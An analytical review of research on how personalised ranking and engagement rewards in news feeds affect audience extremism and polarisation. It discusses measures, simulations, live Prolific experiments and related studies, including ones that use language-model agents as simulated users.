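An experiment with people comes closer to the random-group control. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023), in *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, built 16 online networks of 96 people, each person with six neighbours. They mixed liberals and conservatives as thoroughly as possible in eight networks and separated them in the other eight, without telling anyone their neighbours' politics. People who received a false message favouring their own side were about equally likely to pass it on (36.5% when separated, 35.8% when mixed), but average exposure to such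 messages was 70.6% in the separated networks and 35.5% in the mixed ones. All the networks had the same size and shape, so the difference in exposure must come from who was next to whom. The experiment concerned misinformation and had no ranking algorithm, but it shows that grouping like-minded people can have a large effect on exposure when the size of the audience stays fixed.

### How the two audience measures behave

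If s is the stance of a clicked item on the five-point scale and |s| its distance from the centre, the formulas for the two measures are:

> audience extremism = average of |s| over all clicks
>
> audience polarisation = average of s over right-leaning users' clicks − average of s over left-leaning users' clicks

Extremism runs from 0 to 2. Polarisation runs from −4 to 4, and is negative if each side mostly reads the other's news. Clicks by centre users count towards extremism only. D'Ignazi and colleagues also tried a version of polarisation that includes the centre group, and the conditions came out in the same order. In their live experiment, they used only the last 200 of the roughly 250 clicks in each run, because the earliest clicks still reflect the random starting order.

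The choice between these measures can determine which feature appears to matter. Suppose there are 100 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning readers whose behaviour is mirrored. At the start, 50 on each side click a centrist article, 30 click an extreme article from their own side, and 20 click an extreme article from the opposite side.

| Clicks per 100 readers on each side | Centre | Own extreme | Opposite extreme | Audience extremism | Audience polarisation |
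|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 15 swap the opposite extreme for their own | 50 | 45 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 40 leave the centre, half for each extreme | 10 | 50 | 40 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The swap quadruples polarisation but does not change extremism. The move out of the centre nearly doubles extremism. Because the new clicks on the two extremes cancel out in each group's average, polarisation stays the same.

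In the theory of Germano and colleagues, personalisation works much like the swap and a high reward much like the move outward. If the two features had exactly these effects, a researcher would blame personalisation after measuring only polarisation, or the reward after measuring only extremism. The real contrast should be milder, because readers who leave the centre usually favour their own side and the reward therefore raises polarisation too.

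The same problem arises outside news feeds. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of mathematical models, notes that the average distance from a neutral opinion cannot distinguish two hostile camps from a population that agrees on one extreme. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (2021) describes a model in which measures based on the variance of opinions always fall to zero, while measures based on groups settle at a value that depends on the social network. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same simulation that polarisation disappears or that it persists, depending on the measure they use.

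Audience polarisation measures only the distance between group averages, so it also misses some things that people mean by polarisation. *SimPol* (2026), a simulation study of European countries, lists the distance between groups alongside overall spread, agreement within each group and whether the groups are similar in size. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) finds that the countries that look polarised on one measure generally aren't the ones that look polarised on another. If all right-leaning readers click moderate-right articles, their average stance is 1. It is also 1 if half of them click extreme-right articles and half click centrist ones, although the group is then far less united. Publishing the share of each group's clicks that goes to each stance avoids this ambiguity and takes little extra work.

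### From exposure to feelings

Both audience measures concern clicks, which fall between what a feed shows and what its readers come to believe.

| Outcome | Typical measurement | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Average position of items of each stance in each group's list | The ranking shows left and right different or more extreme news |
| Clicks | Audience extremism and audience polarisation | The ranking changes what people choose to read |
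| Opinions | Survey answers on an issue before and after | The feed moves people's positions |
| Affective polarisation | Warmth towards one's own side minus warmth towards the other | The feed changes how people feel about opponents |

λ and η affect exposure most directly, and a researcher can measure it before anyone clicks. But exposure is the least informative outcome about readers, who may scroll past whatever the ranking promotes. Clicks depend on both the ranking and readers' own preferences, so a difference in clicks between conditions is evidence about the feed only if the same kinds of people were in each condition. An item's points total is unsuitable as an outcome because η raises it by definition.

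A change in what people click on need not change their opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 participants on a video site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, participants chose what to watch next from four recommendations. A balanced system offered two videos from each side of an issue, and a slanted one offered mostly videos that agreed with the last one watched. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes to gun control or the minimum wage. The choice of opening video did affect moderates' opinions, so the surveys could detect at least some changes. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from longer use or on small, susceptible groups.

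The wider literature has the same gap. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommendation systems from 2020 to 2025 and found more, and more direct, evidence of changes in exposure than of changes in attitudes. A study in which each person sees one list and clicks once can support conclusions only about exposure and clicks. Conclusions about opinions or affective polarisation require surveys, and probably weeks of use.

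### Fixing the primary outcome in advance

A four-condition study with both audience measures produces at least six results: two main effects and an interaction for each measure. If neither feature had any effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level would still be 26%. Adding surveys, topics and different time windows for counting clicks raises that chance further. A researcher who chooses the main result after seeing the data can nearly always find something to report, and can often choose which feature to attribute it to.

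Researchers usually guard against selective reporting by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated plan before the data come in. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment with alternative feed rankings, named ten primary outcomes in advance. Three showed significant effects: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time. Because the list was fixed, readers can see that the other seven showed no significant effect. They can also calculate that ten independent tests would produce three or more false alarms only about 1% of the time.

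Ten primary outcomes are too many for a study meant to separate two features. If the concern is that a feed divides left from right, signed audience polarisation is the natural primary outcome, with audience extremism as a secondary outcome to be reported whatever the result. The plan should also specify the values of λ and η, the window of clicks and the most important comparison. For a platform considering whether to drop personalisation but keep the engagement reward, that comparison is B − E. If the main question is whether the features reinforce each other, the key comparison is the interaction, which takes more runs to measure than a main effect of the same size.

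## Estimating user behaviour and simulating all four conditions

Each run of the ranking rule requires about 250 users, so repeating each of the four conditions ten times would take about 10,000 clicks. Simulation avoids having to collect that many from people. D'Ignazi and colleagues first measured how people click and highlight, then had software make the same kinds of choices many thousands of times at different values of λ and η. The rule needs four inputs: the distribution of users' stances, the position bias β, the click table C and the highlight table H.

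### Measuring behaviour on shuffled lists

On a working feed, the effects of position and preference on clicks are hard to separate. The top article gets many clicks partly because it is at the top, and it is at the top because earlier readers clicked it. D'Ignazi and colleagues removed this feedback by showing each of 432 participants in the United States a freshly shuffled list for every task, so no participant's clicks affected another's list.

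The participants came from Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. The topics were immigration, climate change, gender and vaccination. For each task, participants placed themselves on the five-point scale, saw a list of ten articles and chose the one they would click. They did not have to look at all ten before choosing. They then read the chosen article and could like or share it.

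Shuffling gives every article the same chance of appearing in each position. If the top position gets more clicks than the tenth, position must be the cause, because the articles in both are equally attractive on average. Likewise, if left-leaning users click left-leaning articles more often than others, preference must be the cause, because those articles were no higher in the feed on average.

The estimate of β was 1.09, with an uncertainty of about 0.01. Over the nine steps from tenth place to first, this compounds to the factor of about 2.2 given earlier (1.09⁹). If all ten articles were equally attractive, the top one would get 14% of clicks and the bottom one 7%. Position bias may well be stronger on a real feed, where people can leave without choosing anything. If so, both features would have larger effects.

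The list has two articles of each stance, so a user who ignored an article's politics and its place in the list would click one matching their own stance 20% of the time. The table compares the participants with that benchmark.

| Users | Clicks on their own stance, relative to chance | Share of clicked articles highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme left | About 1.5 times | About 50% |
| Extreme right | About 1.5 times | About 47% |
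| Moderate left and right | Above chance, but less than extreme users | 30–40% |
| Centre | About 2 times | 30–40% |

"Extreme" here describes a person's position on one topic. Many participants who called themselves moderate overall placed themselves at an extreme on particular topics. An engagement reward therefore gives extra influence to people who feel strongly about the topic being discussed, many of whom are not extremists overall.

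An article's stance is less certain than the table suggests. Participants often judged articles labelled extreme to be moderate. When D'Ignazi and colleagues replaced the labels with participants' own judgements, the preference for articles that matched their own views looked even stronger. But participants judged only the article they had chosen, after reading it, and people may see an article they picked as closer to their own view than it is.

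The sample is also small for estimating some of the simulation's inputs. H has 25 entries, one for each combination of user stance and article stance. If every participant did one task on each topic, each topic has 432 clicks, or an average of about 17 per entry. A highlight rate of 40% based on 17 clicks has a standard error of 12 percentage points, and estimates for rarer combinations, such as centre users reading extreme-right articles, are even less certain.

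### Results for the four conditions

In each run, the software drew the stances of 250 synthetic users from the measured distribution, then used β, C and H to draw each user's click and possible highlight. D'Ignazi and colleagues did 1,000 runs for every pair of settings on a grid, with λ from 0 to 1 and η from 0 to 100. The η values were spaced logarithmically, so the grid includes moderate rewards as well as the very large one.

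Audience extremism and audience polarisation both rose whenever λ or η rose across the grid, so each feature made both worse whether the other was on or off. Polarisation rose faster with λ than with η.

They then simulated the four corner conditions separately for each topic:

- The condition with both features had the highest extremism and the highest polarisation on every topic.
- Personalisation alone produced more polarisation than the reward alone on every topic.
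- Personalisation alone produced more extremism than the reward alone on two topics and about the same amount on the other two.

D'Ignazi and colleagues conclude that personalisation had the stronger effect on both measures. This is right for polarisation but slightly too strong for extremism, where the two features had nearly equal effects on half the topics. The order of the four conditions is also not enough to determine whether the features reinforce each other.

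### Why personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation

Given the measured behaviour, personalised ranking changes the influence of users' clicks much more than the engagement reward does. At λ = 1, right-leaning users' clicks do not count at all in the left-leaning users' list. At η = 100, an extreme user who highlights half of their clicks adds an average of 51 points per click, and a moderate who highlights 30% adds 31. The reward makes the extreme user about 1.6 times as influential as the moderate, but both users' clicks still count.

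A calculation with round numbers close to the measured ones shows what follows. Suppose there are 1,000 left-leaning users, 600 extreme and 400 moderate, and 1,000 right-leaning users who mirror them. If position made no difference, they would click as follows:

| Users | Own extreme | Own moderate | Centre | Opposite moderate | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 30% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
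| Moderate | 20% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 10% |

Extreme users highlight 50% of the articles they click, and moderate users highlight 30%. The next table ranks the articles by the resulting clicks, or by highlights when the reward is on. It then applies a position bias of 1.09 to calculate what people would click on the ranked list. Articles with equal totals each get the average attention of the positions they occupy.

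| Feed | Left-leaning users' list, from the top | Audience polarisation | Audience extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, clicks only | Centre (540), both moderates (370 each), both extremes (360 each) | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Shared, highlights rewarded | Centre (222), both extremes (156 each), both moderates (153 each) | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Separate, clicks only | Centre (270), extreme left (260), moderate left (250), moderate right (120), extreme right (100) | 1.12 | 1.00 |
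| Separate, highlights rewarded | Extreme left (114), centre (111), moderate left (105), moderate right (48), extreme right (42) | 1.33 | 1.10 |

These invented inputs produce the same pattern as the published simulations. Polarisation is much higher with personalisation alone than with the reward alone, extremism is almost the same in those two conditions, and both measures are highest when personalisation and the reward are combined.

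Centrist articles have a large lead on the shared list because both sides click them. Separate lists take away that advantage and push the other side's articles to the bottom, which is why polarisation rises so much. The reward only moves extreme articles past moderate ones on a shared list, but it can put them first on separate lists because the centrist articles' lead is so small there.

### Assumptions that could change the ordering

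The round-number example assumes that a user highlights every kind of article at the same rate. Suppose instead that extreme users highlight 80% of the own-side extreme articles they click and 37% of the others, so they still highlight 50% overall. With the reward alone, extreme articles then lead the shared list with 202 highlights each, compared with 183 for the centre. Polarisation rises from 0.85 to 1.00 and extremism from 1.01 to 1.19. The reward alone now produces clearly more extremism than personalisation alone, but still less polarisation.

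People do seem to be selective in this way. Germano and colleagues cite Facebook data in which liberals shared left-leaning content about three times as often as moderate content and almost never shared right-leaning articles, and conservatives did the reverse. A simulation therefore needs the full highlight table, not just the average rate for each kind of user, so the limited data behind some entries of H is a real weakness.

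The simulation also allows only one click per user, so extreme users visit no more often than anyone else, even though they highlight more often. On a real platform, the people who like and share most may also visit most. If extreme users in the example visited twice as often, extreme articles would pass moderate ones on the shared list on clicks alone, by 600 to 580, and would lead the separate lists too. The reward would then leave the order of all four lists unchanged. Some of the effect attributed to η in the simulation could therefore come from differences in how much people use the platform.

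Using these three groups increases the effect of personalisation, because the rule separates users by political side and audience polarisation measures the distance between those sides. A platform that grouped people by age or by interest in sport would separate left from right less sharply, so full personalisation would have a smaller effect. A platform that tailored the list to each individual might have a larger effect, since extreme-left and moderate-left users would no longer share a list.

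Preferences in the model never change. If people's tastes moved towards what they had been reading, the effects of both features could grow over months, and a run of 250 single visits cannot show which would grow faster. The supply of articles is also fixed. On a site with hardly any extreme articles, neither feature could promote them. A steady flow of new articles would give each list less time to settle, which would probably weaken the effect of personalisation more than that of engagement rewards, because each personalised list is based on fewer clicks.

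### A model in which viral items bring users together

In *Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System and Users' Opinion*, Davidson and Ye reach a nearly opposite result about popularity. They simulate an endless-scroll video feed that chooses items using both what each user has liked or watched and what is popular among all users. Users can like, dislike or ignore an item. Watching an item also shifts their opinions, by an amount that depends on how long they watch.

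In Davidson and Ye's example, 500 users each scrolled through 1,000 recommendations drawn from 21 items spread evenly from −1 to 1. An item at 0.1, just right of neutral, went viral and collected over 100,000 more likes than the next most liked item. By the end, most opinions had gathered between 0 and 0.2. In all their simulations, the viral items were neutral or nearly so and consistently reduced polarisation. The recommender also did not increase polarisation in an already polarised population.

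The results probably differ because of which users can push an item up. A near-neutral item is fairly close to most people's opinions, so it can collect likes from both sides. Germano and colleagues found that a reward reduces polarisation in a similar case, where extreme and moderate users are equally willing to highlight. Davidson and Ye expect that an extreme item would radicalise users if it went viral, but none did in their runs. The two results could also both be right, because Davidson and Ye measure opinion, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues measure clicks.

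### Language-model agents

Some researchers simulate users with language models instead of tables of click probabilities. Each simulated user is a model instructed to act as a particular person, which reads posts as text and decides what to do. These users can respond to the content of an argument, which a table of click probabilities cannot represent. But their behaviour is harder to explain, and the feed they use often has both personalised ranking and engagement rewards.

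Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a deliberately minimal platform on which 500 agents, with profiles drawn from a large survey of American voters, could post, repost and follow one another. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of follower ties were within a party, based on an average E–I index of −0.84 (the index runs from −1 if all ties are within a party to 1 if all are across parties). More partisan agents also had slightly more followers and reposts.

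Larooij and Törnberg's base platform was close to the condition with both personalisation and engagement rewards. Each agent saw five posts from accounts it followed and five from other accounts, where posts with more reposts were more likely to be shown. The first five differed from agent to agent according to whom they followed, and the other five rewarded engagement. Larooij and Törnberg describe the platform as having no complex recommendation algorithm, but it had this simple one, so we can't conclude from it that social media polarises people without any help from an algorithm.

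Their test of a chronological feed is more informative because it removed the engagement reward but kept the personal half of the feed. It replaced the five most-reposted posts with recent ones and left the posts from followed accounts alone. Attention became much more equal, with the most-followed agent having 56 followers on average, down from 203. But the agents sorted themselves by party as strongly as before, so the reward was not needed for echo chambers in this model. The cause could be the personal half of the feed or the agents' own choices about whom to follow. Finding out which would require adding conditions in which everyone sees the same posts.

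The evidence that this platform amplified extreme users is weak. The correlation between partisanship and followers averaged 0.11 over five runs and was 0.01 in one of them. At the average, partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in followers. The correlation grew when the chronological feed removed the reward, although the results of D'Ignazi and colleagues would suggest the opposite. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that this is because extreme posts stand out more against a neutral background. Another possible explanation is that rewarding reposts makes a few posts hugely successful by luck, which hides the smaller advantage of being partisan.

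In *Towards Recommender Systems LLMs Playground (RecSysLLMsP)*, Bojić, Dodevska and colleagues (2025) varied only how closely posts matched an agent's interests and attitudes. Engagement was highest when the match was closest. But they analysed just three agents, each of which saw 30 posts per scenario, and they say researchers still need to compare such agents with real people. The study demonstrates a method but is too small to support conclusions about feeds.

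### When the feed contains the answer

A simulation can produce like-minded reading simply because its programmer told the feed to match people by opinion. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, used a feed of this kind in 991 simulations of 100-agent societies. Agents' opinions run from −3 to 3, and a post's score has two main parts:

> opinion proximity = 1 − (distance between the reader's opinion and the author's) ÷ 6
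>
> popularity and recency = 1 + β × likes + a bonus for recent posts

The β in this formula is a weight on likes and is unrelated to position bias. The software multiplies each part by its own weight, adds the results and increases the total if the reader follows the author. Proximity ranges from 0 for agents at opposite ends of the scale to 1 for agents who agree completely. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that this makes the recommender mildly favour like-minded posts.

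This is a reasonable choice for a study of personality, which Bin Tareaf varied while holding the feed fixed. It would be poor evidence that personalisation causes echo chambers, because the feed is given agents' opinions directly and shows them content they agree with. A real platform has to infer what people want from their behaviour, and people who share an opinion may want different things.

The same code could still separate the two features after some changes. Setting the weight on likes to 0 would remove the engagement reward. Removing personalisation would require setting the weight on opinion proximity to 0 and switching off the bonus for followed authors. In the personalised conditions, a score learned from each agent's past clicks should replace opinion proximity, so that any echo chambers that still appeared would be a result of the simulation rather than built into its ranking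 rule.

The rule of D'Ignazi and colleagues is partly open to the same objection, since it sorts users by their declared stance. But the ranking learns from clicks, not from the rule, which articles each side prefers. One can check this by giving every user the same row of the click table and the same highlight rates. Any polarisation that remained on average would have to come from the program itself.

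### Checking a simulation against people

A thousand runs per setting make the averages very precise for one set of inputs, but if the highlight rates are wrong, every run repeats the error. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured the uncertainty in their estimates by bootstrapping. They drew 1,000 new samples of the same size from their participants, with some people appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the estimates for each sample. A simulation can use each of these sets of estimates in turn. The ordering is secure against sampling error if personalisation alone has a larger effect than the reward alone in 990 of the 1,000 sets, but not if it does so in only 600.

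The same approach works for assumptions that no sample can settle. In pilot versions of the experiment, D'Ignazi and colleagues found similar behaviour with other layouts and labels. It is more important to vary the number of visits per user, how the platform groups people and how new articles arrive, because these could affect one feature more than the other. For language-model agents, it is also important to vary the model. Larooij and Törnberg repeated their base simulation with two other models and found the same broad patterns.

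A simulation also has to predict data that nobody used to build it. D'Ignazi and colleagues compared theirs with a second experiment on new participants and found broad agreement, but that experiment included only the conditions with neither feature and with both. In the round-number example, the two versions of extreme users' highlighting give identical results in those conditions, so even a perfect match could not show which version was right. They differ only in the condition with the reward alone, where extremism is 1.01 in one version and 1.19 in the other. The most useful new data would therefore come from running a single-feature condition on people.

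Existing platform data can also help test the simulation. Germano and colleagues describe a study of over 10 million American Facebook users in which shares of political news clustered at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport, entertainment and travel did not. A good simulation should reproduce both patterns when given user behaviour measured for each kind of content.

Language-model agents need such tests most, because their behaviour comes from training text and a prompt and may not be based on any measured rates. An agent told to be a conservative may act out what people write about conservatives. Bin Tareaf agrees with critics who call validation the field's central unsolved problem and object that researchers often judge simulations by how believable the conversations look. As one of his controls, he added a neutral topic to every society. He found that a measure had failed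 to replicate across models because the models had different habits in answering questions, not because their societies disagreed about politics.

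## Testing updating rankings on live participants

The simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues assume that people behave the same way on a list that responds to them as they did on shuffled lists. To check this, the team ran a second experiment in which each participant's click and highlight re-sorted the articles for the next person. It compared two of the four conditions, one with neither personalised ranking nor engagement rewards (λ = 0, η = 0) and one with both at full strength (λ = 1, η = 100).

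### The procedure

The 1,534 participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, balanced by gender and political affiliation. Each did the same four tasks as in the first experiment, one per topic, in random order.

For each topic, the software ran six rankings in parallel, three in each condition. This gave 24 trajectories (runs with real users), each with its own random starting order.

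When a participant reached a topic, the software gave them one of these rankings and locked it until they had finished. It then updated the ranking and made it available to another participant. The lock ensured that nobody chose from an out-of-date list and that participants affected the ranking one at a time, as in the simulation. On a busy platform, by contrast, many people read the same version of a feed at once.

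Each trajectory collected about 253 interactions, and only the last 200 counted towards the results. With both features on, the first 50 or so clicks are split among three lists, so if the groups are equally large, each list is based on only about 17 clicks when measurement begins. A list that is still partly random cannot rank any stance much higher than the others, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect.

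### What changed with both features on

Audience extremism was higher with both features on all four topics, and audience polarisation was higher on three. Left-leaning and right-leaning users each made about 20% more clicks on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% fewer on centrist articles. Centre users showed no significant change.

The rankings moved in the same direction. The table gives the average position of articles of each stance, where 1 is the top of the list. Each stance had two articles, so the best possible average is 1.5 and the worst is 9.5.

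| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list, neither feature | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Left group's list, both features | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Centre group's list, both features | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Right group's list, both features | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

On the shared list, centrist articles were nearly always close to the top. With both features on, they fell to the middle of the right group's list and were no longer first on the left group's.

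The change was much larger for the right. Extreme-right articles rose 4.5 places in the right group's list, while extreme-left articles rose 1.9 places in the left group's. One likely reason is that participants in the first experiment leaned slightly left on these topics. If those in the second did too, the shared list already suited left-leaning users better, and separate lists stopped the larger left group from influencing what the right saw. With equal numbers on each side, the two shifts would probably have been more similar.

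The 20% increase is best read as relative, for example from 25% to 30% of a group's clicks. A rough check combines the average positions in the table with the measured position bias of 1.09 and the click preferences from the earlier round-number example. By this estimate, clicks on own-side extreme articles rise by about 15% (4 percentage points) for left-leaning users and 40% (9 percentage points) for right-leaning users. An increase of 20 percentage points would require a much stronger position bias.

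### Why this is only a joint effect

The experiment shows that switching on personalisation and the engagement reward together changes what people click. It does not show how much each contributes, or whether they reinforce each other. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing all four conditions. Their statement that personalisation is the primary driver of polarisation comes from the simulations.

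At η = 100, the order depends almost entirely on highlights, yet the reward did not put the most extreme articles first in the left group's list, where moderate-left articles ranked above extreme-left ones on average. In the right group's list, extreme articles did come first, but clicks alone might have put them there. Testing this would require a trajectory with personalisation and no reward.

The joint effect also includes the effect of splitting the audience, since each separate list is updated using data from fewer people. The experiment had no control that split people into random groups, which would have measured this effect.

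Adding the two missing conditions on the same scale would take another 24 trajectories and about as many participants again. At the £1.50 each participant received, the new participants would cost about £2,300 before fees. That is cheap for the evidence it would provide, though measuring the interaction precisely would cost more.

### How well the simulation predicted the experiment

D'Ignazi and colleagues report strong qualitative agreement between the simulation and the experiment, although they did not design the simulation to predict exact sizes. They say it correctly predicted which topics would have higher extremism and polarisation, and the relative increases between conditions. The match on topics is weaker evidence for the simulation than it sounds, because some topics divide readers more than others whatever the ranking. A simulation that reproduces those differences will correlate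 highly with the measured values even if it predicts the effect of the ranking badly.

Suppose a simulation and an experiment gave these values of audience polarisation:

| Invented data | Simulated, neither | Simulated, both | Simulated change | Measured, neither | Measured, both | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Topic 2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
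| Topic 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Topic 4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

The correlation over the eight pairs of values is 0.94. But the simulation puts the four changes in the reverse of their measured order, so the correlation between simulated and measured changes is −1.

The levels were easier for the real simulation to predict than the changes, because its click and highlight rates for each topic came from people choosing among the same kind of articles in the first experiment. Its predictions of the changes had mixed success. It identified vaccination as the topic most sensitive to the ranking, and vaccination did have the largest increase in extremism and one of the two largest in polarisation. But it also predicted a strong response on gender, where measured polarisation did not increase.

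With only four topics, a random guess would have a one-in-four chance of picking the most sensitive one. The experiment therefore supports the simulation's general prediction that the two features together raise extremism and usually polarisation, but it gives much weaker support to the predicted sizes of these effects. We would need stronger support for those sizes to trust how the simulation divides the effects between the two features.

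### An experiment on beliefs

D'Ignazi and colleagues measured only what people clicked and highlighted. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, tested whether the choice of ranking changes what people believe. They published a longer version under the same title in 2026.

The experiment had two waves. In the first, about 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Half the posts on each topic argued for a claim and half against it. Participants could upvote a post, downvote it or pass, but had to use at least two upvotes and two downvotes per topic. They upvoted 57% of the posts that agreed with their prior belief and 24% of those that disagreed.

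In the second wave, about 1,000 new participants gave their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, saw three posts on the topic and gave their beliefs again. Each person had one of five feeds:

- Random: three posts drawn at random.
- Engagement: the posts with the most votes of any kind, up or down.
- Personalised engagement: the posts with the most upvotes from the participant's own political side.
- Bridging: the posts with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes.
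- Intelligence-based: posts that the other side upvoted and the participant's own side passed over, chosen to improve the accuracy of the group.

Votes in the second wave did not alter the feeds, so the experiment tests how a ranking affects its readers without the feedback loop from votes to ranking.

For the three topics that were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity, Burton and colleagues measured whether the spread of beliefs narrowed. The other three topics were forecasts with a right answer, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. To compare two feeds, they drew many groups of 100 people from each and calculated how often a group from one did better than a group from the other.

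| Rival feed | Bridging did better on consensus | Intelligence-based did better on group accuracy | Intelligence-based did better on individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalised engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |

The engagement and personalised engagement feeds come closest to differing only in personalisation. Burton and colleagues give no figure comparing the two directly, but comparisons with other feeds suggest that the personalised one was worse on every outcome. For example, the bridging feed usually did worse on consensus than the engagement feed but better than the personalised one.

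This still doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because the personalised feed also ignores downvotes. The engagement feed adds up everyone's upvotes and downvotes, so a post that one side loves and the other hates ranks high. The personalised feed counts only approval from the reader's own side. A sixth feed, ranked by everyone's upvotes, would have separated the two changes. Comparing it with the engagement feed would have shown the effect of ignoring downvotes, and comparing it with the personalised feed would have shown the effect of personalisation.

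Comparing the random feed with the engagement feed comes closest to testing engagement weight alone, since neither uses the reader's politics. Bridging did about equally well against both on consensus (35% and 38%), so there is no sign that engagement ranking without personalisation divided people more than random ranking did. The engagement feed also did much better than the random one on accuracy when each was compared with the intelligence-based feed. But moving from the random feed to the engagement feed changes the whole ranking, whereas η adds weight to likes on a feed that already ranks by clicks.

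The percentages are also weaker evidence than they look. Each feed had about 200 participants, so the groups of 100 overlap heavily, and the variation among them roughly equals the uncertainty in that feed's overall result. On a single topic, a figure of 65% would correspond to a one-sided p-value of about 0.35, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The published figures are averages over three topics, so strong effects in opposite directions could average out. Burton and colleagues describe their results as highly topic-specific.

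Two institutional summaries do not clearly distinguish the personalised engagement feed from the unpersonalised one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* says that high-engagement posts seemed insightful to participants but led to more polarised and less accurate beliefs. In the 2024 results, this was true only of the personalised engagement feed. Participants rated the unpersonalised one the least civil of the five feeds, but it did best on accuracy. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* quotes Burton as saying that the intelligence-based feed improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, which is also true only of the personalised version. Readers of either summary could easily attribute these results to engagement ranking alone.

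### Experiments on what people think is normal

*Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, by William Brady and colleagues, reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants in a simulated social media environment. The feeds ranked posts by a weighted combination of passive and active engagement, and over-represented political content that was moral, emotional and aligned with people's own group. Participants overestimated how normal it was to post such content, which partly explained why they intended to post more of it themselves.

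If people copy what they see at the top of a feed, an engagement reward could also polarise the feed by changing what they write, and the effect could grow over time. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, the supply of articles is fixed, so a reward can only rearrange them.

The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their sizes, and it identifies no pair of feeds that differ only in the weight on active engagement. The only alternative it names is a bridging algorithm, which reduced moral and emotional content but made participants underestimate how common some of it was. Bridging changes the aim of the ranking, so comparing it with an engagement feed cannot isolate the effect of η. Content aligned with one's own group may also differ between left and right, in which case it matters whether both sides saw the same feed. The abstract therefore gives no estimate for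 either feature alone. Brady has also tested engagement-based ranking in the field on Bluesky (Northwestern University, 2026).

### Forced clicks

Every participant in D'Ignazi and colleagues' live experiment had to click one article per topic. On a real feed, someone with no interest in immigration would scroll past all ten articles on it. Forcing a click gives that person as much influence on a clicks-only ranking as someone who reads about immigration every day.

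As in the simulation, the design may exaggerate the reward's role, because highlights are the only way for strongly opinionated people to gain extra influence. Participants also have to click, so they can't leave when a list doesn't appeal to them, and the experiment can't measure any effect the ranking might have on leaving.

Burton and colleagues' voting requirement has a similar drawback. Participants had to vote on four of the 12 posts on a topic even if they cared about none of them. This narrows the difference in activity between indifferent and committed people, and an engagement reward has its effect through that difference.

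The measured effect of position, at least, seems realistic. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan and Saha (2025) showed 585 participants the same posts in different orders on an imitation of Reddit's r/popular page. Lower-ranked posts received about 40% less engagement, although participants rarely mentioned rank as a reason for their choices. With a position bias of 1.09, articles in the bottom half of a ten-item list would get about 35% fewer clicks than equally attractive ones in the top half. The two figures are similar, though they do not measure quite the same thing.

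### Stated likes and shares

The highlights were also hypothetical. Participants said what they would do on social media, but no friend or colleague would see the result. People may claim to share more than they really do, especially when an article would embarrass them in public.

Exaggerated highlighting would do little harm if it affected every kind of user and article equally. At η = 100, the order depends on which articles have the most highlights, so doubling every count would not change it. Exaggeration concentrated among extreme users would make the effect of the reward look larger than it is, and exaggeration among moderates would make it look somewhat smaller.

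A lower rate of highlighting would, however, make the rankings depend more on chance. If the real rate were 2%, rather than the 30–50% of the first experiment, a trajectory of 253 clicks would contain about five highlights, or fewer than two for each group's list. With a full reward, one or two people would decide what everyone else in their group saw first. A platform with millions of users does not have this problem on popular posts, but it could on new or obscure ones.

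Real shares also deliver an item directly to the sharer's followers, which the experiment leaves out. The reward in the experiment measures only the effect of a share on the ranking. On a platform, shares would still spread items directly if that reward were removed.

### Visible political labels

Each headline in the live experiment was labelled left, centre or right. Labels make it easier for readers to choose articles from their own side, and the effect of personalisation depends on how strongly they favour that side. If readers are worse at recognising like-minded articles without labels, separate lists would differ less and personalisation would have a smaller effect.

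The labels did not distinguish extreme articles from moderate ones on the same side. Before clicking, participants could judge extremity only from the headline, but they learned more from the article before deciding whether to highlight it. The design therefore makes political side easy to see when participants click and extremity easier to see when they highlight. Personalisation has its effect at the first stage and the reward at the second.

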